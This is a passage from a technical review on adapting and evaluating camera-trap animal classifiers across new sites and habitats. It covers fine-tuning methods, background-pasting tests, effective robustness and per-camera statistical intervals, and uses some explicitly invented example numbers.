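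| Cameras | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Improved fine-tuning | Improved, with labels from all periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best at first | 85.9 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 91.7 |
| Ten worst at first | 65.8 | 51.3 | 78.5 | 89.2 |

Even the improved version brought no average gain at the first ten cameras, so experts would have wasted their time labelling those pictures. It added almost 13 points at the other ten. The results in the last column can't be achieved in practice, because they require labels from periods that haven't happened yet.

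Fine-tuning does harm mainly because a camera records few pictures of most species. On average, the two most common species account for about 71% of a camera's pictures. The network learns to favour them, and may be fine-tuned without any pictures of a species that appears in the next period. Balanced accuracy weights every species equally, so mistakes on rare species lower it more than they lower ordinary accuracy. If 95% of a camera's pictures showed deer and 5% showed foxes, a network that always predicted "deer" would have an ordinary accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

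The improved version makes two changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original network fixed and trains a small number of added parameters. Balanced softmax changes the loss to

−log[n_y exp(s_y) / (n₁ exp(s₁) + … + n_K exp(s_K))],

where s_c is the network's score for species c, n_c is the number of training pictures of that species, y is the correct species and K is the number of species. With 4,500 deer and 50 foxes, equal scores already give the deer a probability of 99% during training. The network therefore doesn't need to raise the deer's score just because deer are common. In use, the system leaves out the counts. Either change alone added less than one point to ordinary fine-tuning, but together they added much more.

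Change over time isn't the only difficulty. When Jeon and colleagues trained on labelled pictures from all periods, ordinary fine-tuning still did worse than no fine-tuning at 214 of the 546 cameras. The improved version did better than no fine-tuning at 474 cameras.

Early updates can also make the network less accurate. At eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, it scored 76.2% without fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned it with the improved version but stopped after a quarter of the periods, it scored 73.1% on later pictures. It scored 77.8% when they stopped after half of the periods and 82.7% when they stopped after three-quarters. The comparison is rough because the test periods differ, but it suggests that a team may need to label pictures for several months before fine-tuning helps.

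A team can't easily tell in advance whether to start updating the network. Its average confidence was only moderately related to its accuracy at a camera, and two simple rules for deciding whether to update after each period did no better than chance. The newest version isn't always the best one to use, because next month may resemble the same season last year more than this month. Going back to an older version sometimes helped, but the researchers chose that version by looking at the test results.

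### Fine-tuning for a whole region

Training on pictures from many cameras in a region provides more examples of each species and avoids waiting for a new camera to collect its own. Fergus did this with DeepFaune, a classifier for European animals, using 42,719 cropped pictures in 28 British classes. On the British test pictures, accuracy with exact species names rose from 56.5% to 88.8%.

Most of this gain came from new labels. For example, DeepFaune labels both British squirrel species "squirrel", although red squirrels are protected and grey ones are invasive. When Fergus counted such group names as correct, DeepFaune scored 91.4%, slightly higher than the British version. The difference may be due to chance, since it was no longer statistically significant when he accounted for similarities between pictures from the same contributor. Starting from a newer version of DeepFaune raised the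 British model's score to 90.6%.

Regional training needed little data. Models trained on a random tenth of the pictures, about 150 per class, reached 88.7% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for models trained on all of them. Training took about 22 minutes on one graphics card. The smaller sample may have been enough because a random tenth still includes many of the cameras, and extra pictures from the same cameras add little new information about other sites.

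The British model also made mistakes that knowledge of the site could prevent. It labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, although the test set contained no fallow deer. Because fallow deer live in Britain, a filter for the United Kingdom would allow that label, and only a more local species list could rule it out.

### Pasting animals onto the new site's background

A camera collects empty frames much faster than pictures of rare animals. *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps* (Rastikerdar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes WildFiT, a system that uses these frames to retrain a small classifier on a computer attached to the camera. WildFiT stores cut-out animals from the original training pictures and pastes them onto recent backgrounds from the site.

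Gao and colleagues varied the background so that the classifier would rely less on scene details. WildFiT instead gives every species the background of one camera, so the same forked tree appears behind both ocelots and tapirs. The program keeps each animal's usual position in the frame, pastes herd animals in groups and matches night animals with night backgrounds. Together, these rules raised accuracy from 82.9% to 86.9%.

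WildFiT also uses the classifier's recent predictions to estimate how common each species is, and pastes more examples of the common ones. These estimates provide much of the information about a single site that its habitat would. WildFiT also pastes 20 extra examples of every species so that the classifier doesn't forget those that haven't appeared recently.

Rastikerdar and colleagues compared WildFiT with two kinds of fine-tuning on real pictures from the new site. The table shows average accuracy at 27 new cameras in the Serengeti.

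| Training at the new site | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real pictures, labelled by the classifier itself | 58.3% |
| Real pictures with correct labels | 71.3% |
| Pasted pictures, one update | 74.7% |
| Pasted pictures, repeated updates (full WildFiT) | 88.9% |

The original classifier scored 70.0% at these cameras, so training on its own labels made it worse and correct labels hardly helped. Again, this is probably because too few species appeared in time. But the comparison allowed only as many labelled pictures as WildFiT had collected backgrounds, and a team with more labels might do better.

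Plain accuracy may also exaggerate WildFiT's advantage. In a related test, accuracy at one camera rose from 3.8% to 98.5%, and every other kind of synthetic picture gave about the same result. Nearly all the test pictures from that camera probably had the same label, perhaps "empty". Recognising a site's empty frames is useful, but it is weak evidence that a classifier can identify rare species.

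Repeated updates work better than a single one because sites keep changing. At three Serengeti cameras, a classifier already trained on early pictures from the site lost 9 to 28 points by the last third of the data. WildFiT therefore monitors the background and the mix of predicted species. When it detects a change in either, it tests the classifier on newly pasted pictures and retrains it only if accuracy has fallen. Over 37 days at one camera, it ran nearly 1,000 of these tests but retrained only seven times, for about three minutes each. The whole system used 11.2 watt-hours, about as much as three AA batteries hold.

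These tests can't detect problems with a species that has no stored cut-outs. The classifier would label such an animal as another species, which would also distort the estimate of which species are common. A team that wants to spot the first rat on an island would have to add cut-outs of rats from elsewhere before installing the camera.

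## Testing a model on both kinds of shift

A model's accuracy on images from ordinary new cameras is a poor predictor of how it would label animals in the wrong habitat, so a team needs several test sets to compare a model that uses habitat with one that ignores it.

### Four test sets

| Test set | Question it answers | Use in choosing a model |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the training cameras | How accurate is the model at familiar sites? | Only to detect faulty training |
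| New cameras in familiar regions | How accurate is it after an ordinary shift? | Yes, with a separate group of validation cameras |
| A held-out region | How accurate is it where species, landscape and equipment all differ? | No |
| Animals pasted onto backgrounds from places where they don't live | How much does the wrong habitat mislead it? | No |

Test images from the training cameras should come from different days than the training images. The first release of iWildCam by Koh and colleagues divided these images at random, so one frame of a burst could be in the training set and the next in the test set. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared this with the current division by date. Under the random division, fine-tuned models had similarly high scores at the training cameras but very different scores at new ones, so a team could have learned almost nothing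 about a model's accuracy at new sites from its score at the training cameras.

The choice of validation data can also unintentionally determine whether the selected model uses habitat, because validation on ordinary cameras favours models that use it and validation on pasted animals favours models that ignore it. A team can avoid this by training several models of each type, picking the best of each type on the validation cameras, and comparing those two on all four test sets. If the team adjusts a model after seeing its score in the held-out region, it needs another region for the final test.

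### From the Serengeti to the American Southwest

Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, trained models on cropped camera-trap images from the Serengeti and tested them on Beery and colleagues' images from the American Southwest. They did not test American-trained models on the Serengeti images. The American test images come from two groups of cameras. Group A also supplied the training images for the models trained in America, while group B was new to every model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

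| Model | Trained on | Serengeti | America, group A | America, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No camera-trap dataset | – | 39.1 | 34.7 |
| CLIP with adapter | Serengeti | 84.8 | 27.5 | 16.2 |
| CLIP with adapter | America | – | 79.5 | 69.1 |
| WildIng | Serengeti | 90.7 | 50.1 | 40.0 |
| WildIng | America | – | 84.1 | 75.8 |

An adapter is a small set of trainable layers added to a fixed network. Training one on African images cut CLIP's accuracy at the group B cameras by more than half.

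The drop from 84.8% to 16.2% is hard to interpret because the African data have 46 classes and the American data 16, many of them different. Comparing the two adapters on the same American images is more informative. At the group B cameras, the adapter trained in America was 53 points more accurate. Even this gap doesn't measure the effect of habitat, because the species and equipment also differed and cropping had removed most of the background. A team with its own held-out region could narrow down the cause of a drop by scoring only the species that occur in both regions.

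Researchers can also use unadapted CLIP to check whether one test set is harder than another. The unadapted model scored 4.5 points lower on group B than on group A, although it had trained on neither. The adapter trained in America scored 10.4 points lower on group B, so harder pictures may account for nearly half of that drop.

WildIng, Santamaria and colleagues' method, also has a model describe each animal in words, and compares this text with species descriptions written by ChatGPT. A written description is meant to depend less on the place than an image does. The WildIng figures for the Serengeti and America come from different versions of the model, because the researchers also retrained the image network for the tests within one region. Training on African images seems to have contributed little at the group B cameras, where a version with the same species descriptions but no training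 on camera-trap images reached 39.1%, compared with 40.0% for the full model.

### Pasting animals into the wrong habitat

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues developed the background test in *Noise or Signal* (2020). Moayeri and colleagues later used it on attack-trained classifiers. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and pasted the objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks, each trained on a different version of the pictures.

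| Training pictures | Unaltered test pictures | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 |
| Pasted onto same-class backgrounds | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 |
| Pasted onto random backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 |

Random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of the standard network in the first row by 32 points. Pasting caused about 12 of these, since accuracy fell by that much even when the new background suited the object. The mismatch between object and background caused the other 20.

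The same comparison can be made for accuracy on unaltered pictures, shown in the first column. Training on random backgrounds lowered it by 12.7 points and training on same-class backgrounds lowered it by 10.9, so losing the link between object and background can account for only about 1.8 points of the drop.

Xiao and colleagues also looked for the most damaging backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background caused the network to predict the background's class instead of the object's. Like an adversarial loss, this figure doesn't measure how often such combinations occur. In the unaltered pictures, the background caused the standard network to make a mistake in about 3% of cases, while the network relied on the background to classify the object correctly in about 35%. The second figure is probably too high, because it includes objects that the network failed to recognise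 only because of the pasting.

A camera-trap team can build a similar test in four steps:

1. Take pictures of animals from the test cameras and check the cut-outs by hand.
2. Paste each animal onto an empty frame from another test camera, in the same habitat, that has recorded the species.
3. Paste the same animal, at the same size and position, onto an empty frame from a place where it doesn't live. Match day with day and night with night.
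4. Subtract the accuracy in step 3 from the accuracy in step 2 to get the harm from the wrong habitat.

The difference in accuracy between the original pictures and those in step 2 measures the combined harm from pasting and changing the scene. None of the empty frames should come from training cameras, because a familiar detail such as a forked tree could mislead the model in any habitat.

A plain background can't replace a background from the same habitat. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses black, white and random-noise backgrounds to test what a model can recognise from the object alone. But a black background is unusual too, and in Xiao and colleagues' data, the standard network scored 63.2% on black backgrounds, ten percentage points lower than on backgrounds from the same class.

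The test on pasted pictures may understate how often a model that relies on habitat would err on blurred animals, because hand-checked cut-outs tend to show clear ones. It may also overstate how much training on pasted pictures protects a model, if the model ignores the landscape only where it detects pasted edges. Even a few dozen real photographs of animals outside their usual habitat would be a useful check.

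### Effective robustness

Models that do better at the training cameras usually do better at new ones too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness to measure any improvement beyond this:

effective robustness = (score at new sites) − β(score at training sites),

where β gives the score at new sites that ordinary models with the same score at the training sites typically reach. On the shifts examined in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), adding more training data of the same kind raised accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

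Miller and colleagues estimated β for iWildCam by training many networks, transforming their scores to stretch the scale near 0 and 100%, and fitting a line to the results. The line explained 88% of the variation among 66 networks pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among 63 networks trained from scratch.

The domain-invariant methods that Gao and colleagues tested show why effective robustness isn't enough. The table replaces the published line with a rough one, fitted to their scores for standard training, RandAugment, Cutout, MixUp and CutMix:

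predicted score = 30.7 + 1.38 × (score at training cameras − 46.8).

| Method | Training cameras | New cameras | Predicted at new cameras | Effective robustness | Change from standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 46.5 | 30.2 | 30.3 | −0.1 | – |
| DeepCORAL | 42.4 | 30.3 | 24.6 | 5.7 | +0.1 |
| CDAN | 41.2 | 28.6 | 23.0 | 5.6 | −1.6 |
| IRM | 39.4 | 27.8 | 20.5 | 7.3 | −2.4 |

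IRM has the highest effective robustness but is less accurate on images from new cameras than standard training. The exact figures are uncertain because the line was fitted to scores between 45 and 49, but Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion using the line from Miller and colleagues.

The last column corresponds to what *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* calls relative robustness, a method's direct effect on accuracy after the shift. A useful method should improve both relative and effective robustness. Even then, effective robustness is a poor way to rank methods. By the rough line, pasting animals onto any background scores 3.6 and same-species pasting scores 1.1, although same-species pasting is more accurate at both familiar and new cameras. In a more extreme example from Miller and colleagues, replacing some of a model's answers with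 random guesses lifts it above the line.

The line also depends on how the team trains and tests its models. In iWildCam, penalising large weights during fine-tuning seemed to raise networks above the line, but the most accurate networks had no such penalty. The Camelyon17 tumour slides have no useful line, because networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new one.

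*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher in-domain accuracy have lower out-of-domain accuracy. To remove mislabelled empty frames, Miller and colleagues kept test images labelled as animals only if MegaDetector was at least 95% confident that it had found an animal. This made the trend slightly clearer.

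### Reporting results from 48 sites

Because pictures from one camera aren't independent, the uncertainty in a score depends mainly on the number of cameras.

Suppose a team tests a model on 42,791 images from 48 new cameras, as in iWildCam. The other numbers in this example are invented. The average of the 48 accuracies is 74%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. A 95% interval for the average at similar cameras is

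74 ± 2.01 × 18/√48 = 74 ± 5.2.

Treating every image as independent would give an interval of only about ±0.4, which is far too narrow.

A second model averages 72%, and its interval overlaps heavily with the first model's. Because both models were tested on the same cameras, the team should calculate the difference at each camera. If the 48 differences average 2.0 points with a standard deviation of 6, the interval for the average difference is 2.0 ± 1.7 points, or 0.3 to 3.7. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 140 cameras.

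The team should also plot the accuracy at every camera, with the number of images, because the average can be high even if the model fails at a few sites. Accuracy at a camera with one image can only be 0% or 100%, so the plot should mark or omit cameras with very few images. The worst tenth of 48 cameras is only about five, so any statement about them is uncertain.

Macro F1 needs a different calculation. One option is to draw 48 cameras at random with replacement, pool their images, recalculate both models' scores, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences between the two scores gives the interval. Miller and colleagues decided against resampling individual images because many species in their data had ten or fewer test images, so some resamples would leave out whole species and bias macro F1.

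Resampling cameras has the same problem. A species recorded at only one of the 48 cameras is missing from 36% of the resamples, whereas one recorded at five is missing from 0.5%. The team could calculate the interval for species recorded at five or more cameras and list the others with raw counts, such as "7 of 9 images correct, from 2 cameras".

If several cameras belong to one project, the team should resample whole projects. An interval for a held-out region applies only to other cameras in that region, no matter how many cameras the region has.

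### Choosing between two models

The following table compares a model that uses habitat with one that ignores it. All the numbers are invented, and the results for new cameras come from the example above.

| Test | Uses habitat | Ignores habitat | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from training cameras | 84% | 80% | +4 |
| 48 new cameras, average | 74% | 72% | +2.0 (0.3 to 3.7) |
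| 48 new cameras, level that the worst tenth fall below | 48% | 47% | +1 |
| Held-out region | 55% | 57% | −2 (−8 to 4) |
| Pasted, same habitat | 80% | 79% | +1 |
| Pasted, wrong habitat | 62% | 78% | −16 |

Neither model is clearly better in the held-out region, but both do so much worse there that the team shouldn't use them in a new region without a local test. The wrong habitat lowers the first model's accuracy by 18 points and the second's by 1. If accuracy drops by the same amounts on real photographs of out-of-range animals, it would be about 74 − 18 = 56% for the first model and 72 − 1 = 71% for the second.

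Using habitat therefore avoids 2 errors per 100 ordinary images and causes 15 extra errors per 100 images of out-of-range animals. If such animals appear in a fraction q of images, and each error on them costs c times as much as an ordinary error, the net saving from using habitat per 10,000 images is

200(1 − q) − 1,500qc,

measured in ordinary errors. A negative result means that ignoring habitat is better.

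| Share of images with out-of-range animals | Equal cost (c = 1) | 20 times the cost | 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +198 | +170 | +50 |
| 1% | +183 | −102 | −1,302 |
| 4% | +132 | −1,008 | −5,808 |
| 15% | −55 | −4,330 | −22,330 |

If all errors are equally bad, the model that uses habitat is better until out-of-range animals make up about 12% of images. If errors on those animals are 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.7%, and at 100 times it falls to 0.13%. A team counting common species would probably choose the model that uses habitat, and a team watching for the first rat on an island would choose the one that doesn't.

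The uncertainty in the two-point advantage at ordinary cameras matters most near these thresholds. At a share of 1%, if all errors count equally, using habitat is better across the whole interval from 0.3 to 3.7 points. At 4%, if errors at the other cameras count 20 times as much, ignoring habitat is better across the same interval. But at 4% with all errors counting equally, the net saving from using habitat could be between −31 and +295, so the team would need more test cameras to be confident in its choice.
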